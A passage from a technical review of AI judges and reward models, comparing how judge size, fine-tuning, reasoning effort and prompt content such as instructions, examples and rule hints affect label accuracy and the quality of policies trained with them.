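| 4 billion | 75.5 | 69.5 | 92.1 | 67.9 |
| 8 billion | 78.2 | 73.4 | 91.9 | 70.1 |

The RewardBench 2 score rises by 17 points over this range, while the JudgeBench score hardly changes above 1.7 billion parameters. On RM-Bench, almost all of the larger models' improvement is on the hard pairs. The gap between easy and hard pairs falls from 36 points to 22, so the larger models are still misled by style, but less easily.

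Other systematic errors depend on the judge's base model. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model ranks texts written by its own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. A larger model from the same family might not correct this.

### Parameter count and capability

A newer model can match a much larger old one. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compared three candidate judges for use in training. Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters scored 84.0 on JudgeBench and 76.5 on RewardBench 2. The older Qwen3 with 235 billion scored 77.5 and 76.1, and needed four computing nodes instead of one. The third candidate, a Qwen3.5 model that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, scored 79.1 on JudgeBench, above the older model, but only 65.5 on RewardBench 2. It did especially badly on questions with several correct answers, which a judge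 should rate about equally. In Cao and colleagues' results, agreement also rose between generations, from 67.2% for the 27B Gemma 3 to 71.6% for the 31B Gemma 4.

A model's training before it becomes a judge can matter more than its size. Malik and colleagues built reward models from several versions of Llama 3.1 with the same preference data. The instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter version led to a score of 72.8 on RewardBench 2, compared with 64.9 for the base version. Moving from the 8-billion instruction-tuned model to the 70-billion one added only 3.3 points, although they tuned the training settings mostly at the smaller size. Model family also matters. With Liu and colleagues' data, an 8-billion Llama 3.1 model scored 84.1, almost 6 points more than the Qwen3 model of the same size. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports differences of up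 to about 14% between reward models of similar size.

With enough training in judging, a small model can beat a large one that has had none. Liu and colleagues' model scored 84.1, above Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5), two of the leading general models of mid-2025. In Cao and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on about 35,000 labelled pairs raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 from 63.8% to 72.9%. That is about the same as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and scored 72.7% without fine-tuning. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gained less from the same training, so the gap between the two sizes shrank from 7.0 points to 2.7.

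These comparisons favour the trained judges in some ways. Cao and colleagues took the training and test pairs from the same 17 datasets, so fine-tuning also taught the model the preferences specific to each dataset, an advantage that may not carry over to a new task. Liu and colleagues' small models relied on a lot of human work. In an early round of data collection, filtering new pairs with language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points when people did the filtering.

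Letting a judge reason for longer can also improve its labels without changing the number of parameters. Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.8 on JudgeBench at low reasoning effort, 81.9 at medium and 86.2 at high. The effect can disappear on easier judgements. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges classified answers with 96.5% accuracy at default effort and 96.4% at low effort.

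Laddha and colleagues found that the effect of reasoning depends on both the subject and the size of the judge. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 71.4% to 94.6% on questions about what a pronoun refers to. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges they tested both ways did better with a one-word verdict. Across all subjects, reasoning raised the accuracy of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 8.5 points and lowered that of the 14-billion-parameter one by 1.6, narrowing the gap between them from 22 points to 12.

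*JudgeSense* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters as judges and found that larger models did not consistently give more stable verdicts when the prompt was reworded. A comparison of judge sizes that uses only one wording, such as Lee and colleagues', may therefore partly measure how well that wording suits each model.

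## Judge size and the quality of the trained policy

Lee and colleagues tested whether more accurate labels lead to a better policy, using the Reddit summaries on which they had compared PaLM 2 judges. They trained one policy on labels from PaLM 2 L and another on labels from PaLM 2 XS, which agreed with people's about 15 percentage points less often. Both policies started from the same XS model, fine-tuned to write summaries, so the XS judge was no larger than the policy it helped to train. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on L's labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and the policy trained on XS's labels 68% of the time. This 3-point difference is much smaller than the difference in label accuracy and could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

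### Why the difference shrank

Part of the difference between the judges disappeared before policy training began. The reward models trained on their labels were only about 8 points apart in accuracy, probably because some of the XS judge's random mistakes cancelled out. Both reward models were also PaLM 2 XS models, which may have been too small to reproduce every distinction the L judge made.

The way Lee and colleagues chose the final policies may have narrowed the gap further. From each run, they took four high-reward saved versions of the policy and had a separate language model compare their summaries with the starting model's. They also read about a dozen examples, then kept the best version. Such screening probably helps most when the judge is poor, since it can discard versions in which the policy has gone wrong.

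Length also contributed to both win rates, since people tend to prefer longer summaries and training had made the policies write more. Lee and colleagues used a regression to estimate how often each policy would win if its summaries were as long as the starting model's. Both win rates fell to 59%, which removes the L judge's lead. The estimate depends on how accurately the regression models the effect of length on people's choices.

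However, comparing two policies by their win rates against the same weak opponent can understate the difference between them. Lee and colleagues trained another pair of policies on labels from two different prompts, and these beat the starting model 63% and 67% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those rates imply that the better policy should beat the other 54% of the time, but it won 59% when people compared the two directly. The same calculation predicts about 54% for the L-labelled policy against the XS-labelled one. Lee and colleagues report no direct comparison of that pair, so the true gap could be larger.

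How the judge's verdicts were used to train the policy mattered at least as much as the judge's size. In one run, the XS judge scored every summary directly during training, without a reward model fitted to its labels. The resulting policy beat the starting model 74% of the time, slightly more often than the policy trained on the L judge's labels. In direct comparisons, people preferred the directly scored policy to the one trained on the XS judge's labels 60% of the time.

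### Story writers trained by judges of five sizes

The PaLM 2 experiment used two judges and one policy size. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the size of both the judge and the policy. Their task was creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

Raychev and colleagues started with LitBench, a collection of paired Reddit stories written by people in response to the same prompt. The story with more votes counts as the better one. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter (32B) Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs, and it then picked the higher-voted story in 79% of held-out pairs. This model was the reference evaluator for the whole study. It also labelled about 21,800 pairs of stories, which the researchers used to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

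They trained two kinds of judge at each size. An answer-only judge names the better story immediately and was trained by ordinary fine-tuning on the labels. A thinking judge writes out its reasoning first and was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict.

The policies, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, learned by online DPO (direct preference optimisation). This method trains a language model on preference labels without fitting a separate reward model. At each step, the current policy writes two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the training program drops the pair if the verdicts cancel out. It then adjusts the policy to reduce

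loss = −log σ( β [ log π(chosen)/π₀(chosen) − log π(rejected)/π₀(rejected) ] ),

where π is the probability the policy gives to a story, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference copy of the model, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(π/π₀) in place of the reward r. Reducing it makes the chosen story more probable, relative to the frozen copy, and the rejected one less so. A small β lets the policy move further from the frozen copy, and most runs used 0.02.

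"Online" means that the pairs always come from the current policy, so the judge has to compare stories that may look less and less like the human-written ones it was trained on.

Raychev and colleagues saved the stories the policy wrote for a fixed set of prompts every 10 steps, for about 460 steps. The reference evaluator compared these snapshots with one another, and a Bradley-Terry fit converted the results into Elo ratings. A policy rated d points above another is expected to win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons.

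### What larger judges added

The ratings below are averages over each run's five best snapshots. (The figure marked "about" follows from the published gap between the two kinds of judge.)

| Judge | Policy | Rating with answer-only judge | Rating with Thinking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | about 1326 |
| 8B | 4B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 14B | 4B | 1630 | 1437 |
| 4B | 8B | 1645 | 1402 |

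With answer-only judges, the policy kept improving even when the judge was larger than the policy. The 4B policy gained 46 points when the judge's size increased from 4B to 8B, and a further 117 when it increased to 14B. This is evidence against the idea that a judge needs only as much ability as the policy it grades, although it does not show that judging stories is harder than writing them. The 4B policy trained with the 14B judge also came within 15 points of the 8B policy trained with the 4B judge. A developer needs the judge only during training but runs the policy every time someone uses it, so training a smaller policy with a larger judge could save money in the long run.

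Thinking judges gave a less regular result. The policy's rating rose by about 162 points from the 4B judge to the 8B judge, then fell by 51 points with the 14B judge. The best snapshot was also rated higher with the 8B judge (1507) than with the 14B judge (1451). Thinking judges usually trained worse policies than answer-only judges of the same size, even though they agreed with the reference evaluator more often on a fixed set of pairs.

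Raychev and colleagues fitted the rating as a linear function of the logarithms of judge size and policy size, across all 16 combinations of judge size, policy size and kind of judge. In this fit, doubling the judge's size added 136 Elo points with answer-only judges and 116 with Thinking judges. By the formula above, a policy with a 136-point lead wins about 69% of comparisons, and one with a 116-point lead wins about 66%. Doubling the policy's size added 176 points with answer-only judges and 119 with Thinking judges.

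The gains behind these averages are uneven. Between 4B and 14B, answer-only judges added 163 points over 1.8 doublings, or about 90 per doubling. Larger gains among the smallest judges, whose ratings appear only in plots, must therefore account for much of the 136-point average. The fit's typical error is about 51 points, the same as the drop between the 8B and 14B Thinking judges. Each combination had only one training run, so that drop may be noise.

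Some other choices had more effect than doubling the judge's size. With a 4B judge and a 4B policy, the policy's peak rating was 476 when the answer-only judge was an ordinary Qwen3 model and 961 when the judge had been trained on the reference evaluator's labels. In a separate set of runs, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from 357 to 1122. Each of these comparisons has its own rating scale, so the ratings can't be compared with those in the table. The effect of β suggests another reason why judges of different sizes can produce similar policies: when a policy has to stay close to its starting point, a better judge can improve it only slightly more than a worse one.

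### How much depends on the reference evaluator

The reference evaluator, which rated the policies, also produced the judges' training labels. A larger judge may have trained higher-rated policies because it imitated this evaluator more closely, rather than because it was better at recognising good writing. The evaluator, judges and policies also all came from the Qwen3 family. The evaluator was an answer-only model, which might have favoured policies trained by answer-only judges.

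Raychev and colleagues did a small check with another evaluator, a 235B Qwen3 model given different instructions. It compared stories from policies trained by answer-only judges with stories from policies trained by Thinking judges, using the best-rated snapshot of each. The policies trained by answer-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split.

The Elo ratings predict a much clearer result:

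| Size of both judges | Gap in peak rating | Wins predicted by the gap | Wins in the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 135 | about 27 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| 14B | 269 | about 33 of 40 | 25 of 40 |

In both rows, the predicted win rate lies outside the 95% interval around the observed one. A lead of more than 100 points under one evaluator can thus mean little under another. Raychev and colleagues compared different kinds of judge in this check but did not repeat it for judges of different sizes, so the gain of 136 points per doubling was measured only with the original evaluator.

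The ratings also call for caution because they measure how well single stories do in comparisons, not how varied the stories are. In the run with a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories from the best-rated snapshot began with the same line. A reader would notice this after a few stories, but a judge that sees only two stories written for one prompt can't detect it, and a larger judge of the same kind couldn't either.

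Results from the best snapshots also somewhat overstate the policies' quality, because the snapshots were selected using the reference evaluator. By the end of training, ratings had fallen from their peak by an average of 60 points with answer-only judges and 130 points with Thinking judges. A developer without access to the reference evaluator would not know when to stop training.

### Image and video generators

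Human ratings provide firmer evidence for image and video generators. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance trained InternVL vision-language models with 1 to 26 billion parameters as judges. Each judge receives a new image and a reference image made from the same prompt, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the new image is better. They used each judge to train two image generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0, and a ByteDance video generator, Seedance 1.0.

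Evaluators scored the images out of 100 on whether they showed the main elements of 240 prompts. For videos, they compared the trained generator with the untrained one. The table gives the share of videos they found better minus the share they found worse.

| Judge | FLUX.1-dev images | Seedream 3.0 images | Seedance 1.0 videos from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 74.1 | – |
| 1B | 70.7 | 74.9 | +28% |
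| 2B | 72.4 | 75.3 | +32% |
| 4B | 72.2 | 79.5 | +41% |
| 8B | 73.0 | 81.6 | +45% |
| 26B | 73.6 | 84.8 | +49% |

The two image generators respond very differently to the same judges. With a 2B judge, FLUX.1-dev had already made 5.4 of its 6.6 points of improvement, while Seedream 3.0 had gained only 1.2 points and gained another 9.5 with larger judges. Since the larger judges improved Seedream so much, the judges can't be the whole reason FLUX.1-dev plateaued. Something about the generator, or the ways it could be trained, must also limit its improvement.

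The size of the generator is one likely factor. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of Seedream about a fifth as large. Replacing the 8B judge with the 26B judge raised the smaller generator's score by 1.8 points, from 65.5 to 67.3, compared with 3.2 points for the full model. A small policy may be unable to use the finer distinctions in a larger judge's scores, which would also fit the small gap between the two PaLM 2 policies.

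Here too, training can make up for part of a judge's smaller size. When Wu and colleagues trained the 8B judge on written explanations from a stronger model, Seedream's score rose from 81.6 to 83.6, which is more than half the gain from replacing the 8B judge with the 26B one.

*PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) computes a reward from a vision-language model without asking it to judge the image. The method shows the model the generated image and asks for a description. The reward is the average log-probability the model assigns to the words of the original prompt as its answer. If the prompt includes a red umbrella and the image leaves it out, for example, the words "red umbrella" become less probable and the reward is lower.

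They trained the image generator Z-Image with this reward, using either the 8B or the 32B version of Qwen3-VL as the judge. Gemini 3 Flash then compared images from the trained and untrained generators for 2,000 detailed prompts. The other rows give scores on public benchmarks that measure how closely images follow a prompt.

| Measure | Untrained Z-Image | Reward from 8B | Reward from 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
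| Wins minus losses against untrained generator | – | +18.3 points | +26.8 points |
| GenEval | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| DPG-Bench | 86.90 | 87.15 | 87.92 |
| TIIF-Bench, long prompts | 83.16 | 87.69 | 88.94 |
| TIIF-Bench, short prompts | 84.91 | 89.08 | 88.50 |

The larger model gave better results on every measure except the short prompts of TIIF-Bench, where the smaller 8B model did slightly better. The 8B model produced most of the larger model's gain on the long TIIF-Bench prompts, but less than a third of it on GenEval, which tests things like counting and the position of objects.

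The set-up may have favoured the 32B model, which wrote the captions used as training prompts in both runs. The reward measures the probability a model assigns to those captions, so the 8B model was scoring text in another model's style. Liu and colleagues recommend using the same model for captioning and scoring, because different models tend to write different captions.

They also asked the 32B model to score images in the usual way, by writing a number. The generator trained on these scores lost slightly more comparisons against the untrained one than it won (31.3% to 28.0%). The 32B model often gave the same score to every image made from a prompt, so the generator had nothing to learn from on those prompts. An 8B model with a fine-grained reward was far more useful than a 32B model with a coarse one. Direct scoring worked well with PaLM 2, but Lee and colleagues averaged all ten possible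 scores, weighted by their probabilities, so two summaries could receive different rewards even if their most likely score was the same.

### Thresholds in early vision-language rewards

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) found similar size effects in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, using much smaller models to guide agents in simulated worlds. The models were versions of CLIP, which matches images with text. They compared the agent's current view with descriptions of several possible goals. The reward was 1 if the view matched the agent's own goal clearly enough and 0 otherwise.

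Researchers varied the size of CLIP from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters in Playhouse, a simulated home where the agent finds, lifts and moves objects. Larger models recognised success more accurately in recorded episodes. Agents trained only on CLIP's rewards also did better by the simulator's own measure of success when the rewards came from larger models. The results are plotted as curves, which all fall in order of model size.

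A policy does not always improve steadily as its judge gets better at recognizing the task. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* trained a simulated humanoid robot to kneel, using rewards from four CLIP models. It measured how far each reward was from human labels of kneeling and non-kneeling poses with EPIC distance, which ignores differences between rewards that would not change the best policy. The distance fell smoothly as the models grew, but the robot's success rate was 0% with each of the three smaller models and 100% with the largest.

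A threshold like this can arise when a task counts only as done or not done. The reward may become steadily more accurate while a wrong pose still scores highest, and the policy learns that pose until kneeling scores highest. The first two increases in size improved the reward but not the policy's measured performance, so measuring the policy alone would have missed this progress, and measuring the reward alone would have missed the jump that followed.

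The jump in success rate was measured on one task, with two training runs per model. It also depended on the images given to the model. With the largest CLIP model and the simulator's original graphics, the success rate was 36%. More realistic textures raised it to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. Even then, the robot never learned a different task, crossing its arms. The researchers suspect that CLIP could not distinguish this pose from ordinary standing.

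These two results encouraged others to use larger models. *From Goal-Conditioned to Language-Conditioned Agents via Vision-Language Models* (2024) used one that it describes as ten times the size of those in earlier work. The model's scores were still wrong for some poses, had several separate peaks, and rose and fell sharply with tiny changes in pose. A learning algorithm improves a policy by small steps towards higher reward, so it can get stuck on the wrong peak even if the best pose has the highest score.

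### A minimum size and a plateau in a search task

In *RANGER*, Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues (2026) found both a minimum useful judge size and a plateau in the same experiment. Their agent searches a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "the Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", for evidence that answers a question. At the end of each search, the judge gives a reward of 1 if the collected facts support the answer, 0.5 if they are only relevant, and 0 otherwise. The agent is a small network trained from scratch.

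The judges were three Mistral models with 8, 24 and 128 billion parameters. To test the trained agents, the researchers gave the facts the agents had collected to a language model, which answered 150 questions from the HotpotQA benchmark. Another model marked the answers. With the 24B judge, the agent scored 0.697 on average, compared with 0.673 for a fixed search rule with no learning. With the 8B judge, the agent scored lower than the fixed rule. With the 128B judge, it scored only marginally higher than with the 24B one.

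The 8B judge also gave the highest rewards during training and the 128B judge the lowest, although the agent trained with the 128B judge performed best and the one trained with the 8B judge performed worst. Mikhaylov and colleagues suspect that the small judge often rewarded facts that did not support the answer, which may also have given the agent errors to exploit.

Factors other than the judges may explain most of the plateau. With the 24B judge, the average reward never rose above 0.2, which the researchers take as a sign that the graph often contained no alternative evidence for the fact in question. A stricter judge can't help an agent find evidence that the graph doesn't contain. The same 24B-class model also wrote the final answers in every run, and its mistakes would limit all three agents equally.

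With only 150 questions, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between the two larger judges. The 24B judge's lead over the fixed search rule is fewer than four correct answers. Combining the agent's facts with those found by the fixed rule raised the score much further, to 0.810, without any change to the judge.

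## Task descriptions, rules and examples in the prompt

A developer who can't afford a larger judge can still tell a small one more about the task. Whether this helps depends on what the judge is missing, because a prompt can supply several kinds of task information:

| What the prompt adds | Example | Gap it can fill |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | "Pick up the red key" | The judge doesn't know what counts as better |
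| Facts about the environment | What each colour means in a word game | The judge doesn't know what an event leads to, or has the wrong idea |
| Worked examples | Two summaries, with the better one marked | The judge knows the goal but applies it differently from the people who set it |
| More of the situation | The last 100 moves instead of only the latest | The judge can't see what it needs to compare |

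A more capable judge can fill some of these gaps. It may recall the facts about a well-known game, and it may need fewer examples to apply a standard as people intended. But greater ability doesn't reveal which key the agent is supposed to fetch, the problem in the BabyAI experiment, or what happened in moves that the prompt leaves out. A larger model should therefore make up for missing facts and examples more easily than for a missing goal or missing information about the situation. Real prompts often mix these kinds of information, as the NetHack hint did by naming a goal and listing events that serve it.

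### Instructions and examples for PaLM 2

Lee and colleagues tested eleven prompts with PaLM 2 L, the largest of their three judges. They used the Reddit summaries and two Anthropic datasets of conversations, in which people marked the more helpful or the less harmful of two answers. For summaries, the short prompt told the judge that it was an expert rater and asked which summary was better. The detailed prompt also defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as instructions for human raters do. Some prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning before the judge chose, and some included worked examples. The table gives label agreement for most of the prompts.

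| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, 2 examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, 2 examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, 8 examples | 69.8% | – | – |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning and 2 examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

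On summaries, the definitions added 1.3 points, reasoning added 1.4, and the two together added 1.9. Their effects probably overlap, since a judge that reasons through a comparison may consider accuracy and coverage without being told to. On helpfulness, reasoning added 1.3 points to the short prompt, but the detailed instructions added nothing. Lee and colleagues suggest that instructions help more with summaries because judging them is more complex.

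All of these gains are small compared with the 15-point rise in agreement on summaries from moving from the XS judge to the L judge. Each figure comes from 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so its margin of error is about 1.5 points. Comparisons between prompts are somewhat more precise because all the prompts were tested on the same pairs, but gaps of a few tenths of a point still mean little. Lee and colleagues varied the prompt only with the L judge, so we can't tell from their table whether instructions help a small judge more.

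Worked examples lowered agreement on summaries. With the detailed prompt, one or two examples reduced it by about a point, and eight brought it down from 77.4% to 69.8%, well below the short prompt. The judge's context window doesn't explain the drop, since every prompt fitted inside it. An unlucky choice of examples is harder to rule out, because Lee and colleagues report no check for it with eight examples. They did run the short prompt ten times with one randomly chosen example, and the best run only equalled the 76.1% reached without examples. Their explanation is that the judge already understood the task well enough for examples to be unhelpful or distracting.

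Examples did help with harmlessness. Two of them raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%, the largest gain over the short prompt on any of the three tasks. (The study's text gives the gain as 1.7 points, but the figures in its table differ by 2.7.) The prompt for this task asked the judge to choose the more harmful answer. In one example, a user asks how to embezzle money. One answer avoids the question, the other describes the most common method, and the example marks the second as more harmful. This makes it clear which answer the judge should choose, which may be why examples helped here and not elsewhere. But when the judge also had detailed instructions and had to reason first, two examples lowered agreement from 70.1% to 69.2%.

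Even a small gain in agreement may matter to the trained policy. Lee and colleagues directly compared a policy trained using the detailed prompt with reasoning against one trained using the short prompt. The prompts differed by 1.9 points of agreement, and the first policy won 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for summary length.

The reward models ranked in the opposite order. The one fitted to the short prompt's labels agreed with held-out human labels on 77.9% of pairs, and the one fitted to the detailed prompt's labels on 74.2%. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to its usefulness. The reversal is also a reason to treat the 59% with care, because two policies are too few to separate the effect of a prompt from chance differences between training runs.

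### Rules that contradict what the judge knows

The PaLM 2 judge had reasonable prior knowledge of its tasks, even without instructions. A prompt should matter more when that knowledge is wrong. Klissarov and colleagues created such a case with Wordle in their 2024 comparison of reward forms. A Wordle player guesses a hidden word, and the game colours each letter of the guess green if it is in the right place, yellow if it belongs elsewhere in the word, and black if it isn't in the word.

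To check the judge's preferences, the researchers wrote a near-optimal player in code and used it to estimate the value of each position, meaning the reward a good player can expect from there on. Under the normal rules, the reward fitted to the judge's preferences correlated almost perfectly with these values. When the researchers changed what the colours meant, the correlation became very weak. If green now marked letters that are not in the word, for instance, a judge that relied on the usual rules would mistake a row of greens for a win, even though the player had found no correct letters.

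Hints about the new rules in the prompt brought the correlation back to its earlier level, so the judge could apply unfamiliar rules without further training. This is good evidence that facts in a prompt can correct a judge's preferences, but the result is a correlation with a near-optimal player's values, not the success rate of a trained policy. The judge's prior knowledge of Wordle may also not be the only cause of the failure. The prompt for the normal game lists the meanings of the colours, so if the researchers kept that list for the altered game, the prompt itself contained the old rules.

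They chose to fix this problem in the prompt because the new rules were only slightly harder for the model to predict. The model's perplexity, which is lower when it predicts a text well, was 5.06 for a description of the normal rules and 6.97 for the altered ones.

For a robot-arm task from MetaWorld, they used further training instead. The policy trained on preferences from PaliGemma, their vision-language judge, succeeded only 15% of the time. PaliGemma's perplexity on captions for the camera images was 16.03, which isn't directly comparable with the Wordle figures because those come from a different model. They fine-tuned PaliGemma on images captioned by GPT-4o, and about 100 of these were enough to improve the policy considerably. A written hint would probably have helped less, because PaliGemma seems to have had trouble recognising what the images showed, and it would need to recognise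 that to know when a rule applies.

### Showing the judge more of the situation

Motif's judge compared single NetHack messages, so it could not detect whether an agent was repeating itself. Motif handled repetition outside the judge, by counting how often a message had already appeared. Klissarov and colleagues later tested whether the prompt could handle it instead. They gave the judge pairs of observation sequences to compare and used the prompt to steer it away from highly repetitive ones.

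The resulting agent did about as well as one trained with the count, but only after two other changes to the method. First, the reward model scored recent history rather than the latest observation, because the same message can signal progress the first time and a pointless loop the tenth. Second, the judge labelled new play while the agent trained, rather than a fixed set of sequences in advance. Performance collapsed equally when either change was left out. The fixed labels probably failed because the policy kept changing during training.

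Showing the judge more therefore helped only when the rest of the system could use it. In NetHack, a count is simpler and needs no extra calls to the judge. The sequence prompt is more promising where counting is difficult, as with camera images, because two views of the same scene are rarely identical. However, the study's printed prompt for this experiment is identical to its ordinary NetHack prompt, so anyone who wants to copy the method can't see how the researchers asked for less repetition.

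A longer description can also add detail about the wrong part of the situation. Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, asked language models to predict how people would respond to health apps. The model predicts a reward directly instead of choosing between two options. It reads details about a person preparing to quit smoking, such as how confident they feel, and the message or activity the app has chosen. It then predicts how much effort the person will put in and how their state will change. A learning algorithm turns many such predictions into a policy for the app. The researchers tested each policy on simulated users built from records of real users.

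Researchers compared a basic prompt with an extensive one for three apps about quitting smoking. The extensive prompt added details such as the full text of the message or activity. They used five open models, including Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The basic prompt tended to produce slightly better policies for two of the apps, and the extensive prompt for the third. The predicted rewards generally matched the real ones no better with the extensive prompt than with the basic one, and with some models and apps they matched worse. Step-by-step reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others. The 70-billion-parameter model was usually among the best, but extra text had no consistent effect at any model size.

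The extensive prompt may not have included the details the models needed. Human raters made the same kind of predictions from the basic information and did about as well as the best language models. Both were less accurate than estimates from 40 to 200 real records for each action the app could take. Some raters said afterwards that they needed to know more about the people in the scenarios. The extensive prompt described the app's messages more fully but gave no more information about the person who would read them.

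Albers and colleagues also added two to ten real records to the prompt of the largest model. With enough records, the model better predicted how people's states would change for all three apps. But for one app its reward predictions became clearly worse as the number of records grew, and the policies were no better overall. People in the same state respond differently to the same message, and each record shows only one person's response, so a few records may be a poor guide to the average. Example summary pairs don't have this weakness, because they show the standard that the judge should apply.

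### What a model needs to write reward code

A model that writes a reward function depends much more on the context in its prompt than a model that judges which of two situations is better. The function has to name exact variables from the environment and combine them on a workable scale, whereas a judge can compare situations without a description of how the environment represents them.

In Klissarov and colleagues' MetaWorld tests, GPT-4o's reward code for camera images led to a 79% success rate when the prompt included an expert demonstration of the task, and 0% when it did not. When the code read the robot's position data, background information on the environment's functions helped GPT-4o far more than Llama 3 70B (see the earlier comparison of reward forms). The researchers tried the demonstration only with GPT-4o, so it is unknown whether Llama could have made better use of it than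 of the background information.

*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang et al., 2025) tested context with more models and on a harder task. A four-fingered robot hand has to rotate an object in its grip without dropping it, including when the palm faces down. The study used Eureka's method, in which a language model writes and revises reward functions. The environment had more than 70 variables, compared with about 10 in Eureka's original examples. With Eureka's prompt, the models often mixed up variable types or wrote code that failed to run.

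Field and colleagues added a list of every available variable and its type to the prompt. They also changed how the reward handled success and failure. Eureka adds a fixed bonus for success to whatever the generated code returns. A bonus of 10 has little effect if the code returns values in the thousands, but it outweighs the rest of the reward if those values are near zero. Their prompt instead gave the model a success bonus and a failure penalty as variables, so that its code could scale them to match the rest of the reward.

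They tested each version of the prompt with five models and collected 100 reward functions for every combination. The table shows the solve rate, which is how often the trained hand passed a minimum level of success.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 671B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka's original | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With variable list | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
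| With adjustable bonus and penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| With both | 84% | 28% | 31% | 10% | 16% |

No model succeeded without the adjustable bonus and penalty. The scale of the reward may explain this as much as information does, since the bonus and penalty gave the code more control. They also gave the model a little information about what counts as success. Field and colleagues withheld the exact conditions for success, but the environment code in the prompt names some of the quantities involved, such as the number of fingertips touching the object.

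The variable list is more purely task information, and its value depended on the model. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash failed without it, while Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 did equally well with or without it. These two have the largest published sizes of the five, so their capability may have made up for the missing list. But they also had the lowest solve rates with the full prompt, so size does not predict which models benefit most from good context. The ability to write working code doesn't predict this either, since only 63% of GPT-4o's reward functions ran without errors, compared with over 90% for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

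A low solve rate mostly means that a developer has to try more reward functions. Each model's best reward functions produced similarly good policies, which achieved 5.1 to 5.5 full rotations per episode under the full prompt, compared with 4.9 for a reward tuned by human experts. The order changed again when the researchers tested three of the policies on a real hand. DeepSeek-R1's policy, the weakest of the three in simulation, did best, with an average of 1.37 rotations, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash (1.28), GPT-4o (1.18) and the human-designed reward (0.99). For this task, the choice between five capable models affected the best result less than whether the prompt made any success possible.

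Field and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that overly simple task descriptions were unclear, while overly detailed ones introduced the researchers' own biases about how the hand should move. Those biases would defeat part of the purpose of having a model design the reward.

### Whether information can replace size

The models in the reward-code experiments differ in training and maker as well as size. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives a cleaner comparison of two sizes from one model family, using prompts with and without examples. The judges were the 7- and 30-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, and neither had been trained to follow instructions. Each judge compared pairs of answers for harmlessness, using the 16 instructions from Constitutional AI. The researchers then fitted a reward model to the judge's labels and compared its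 choices with human labels on 2,000 pairs.

| Judge | Agreement without examples | Agreement with examples |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.6% | 40.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | 45.7% | 57.0% |

Random choices would agree with people 50% of the time, and only the larger judge with examples produced a reward that did better than that. Examples raised agreement by 11 points with the 30B judge but only 5 with the 7B judge, even though the smaller judge needed more help. With 2,000 pairs, sampling error alone probably doesn't explain this difference, although repeated training runs could still change it. Bai and colleagues had seen the same pattern at Anthropic, where a judge needed both examples and well over 10 billion parameters to do better than chance on harmlessness.

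Random mistakes would move agreement towards 50%, not below it, so the judges without examples must have made systematic errors. Yang and colleagues suggest two causes. Some of the instructions also ask for a helpful answer, and the more helpful answer to a harmful request is often the more harmful one. A small model may also pick the answer that fits the word "harmful" in the question, even when the question asks for the less harmful one. The same judges did better than chance on helpfulness (60.6% and 66.2%), where the instruction was a single sentence with neither problem.

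A more capable judge may not need the examples. PaLM 2 L reached 69.4% on harmlessness pairs from the same Anthropic collection with the short prompt alone, and two examples added less than 3 points. The comparison is rough because Lee and colleagues measured the judge's own labels, while Yang and colleagues measured reward models fitted to them. Still, the gap between 69.4% and 57.0% suggests that capability can replace examples more easily than the reverse.

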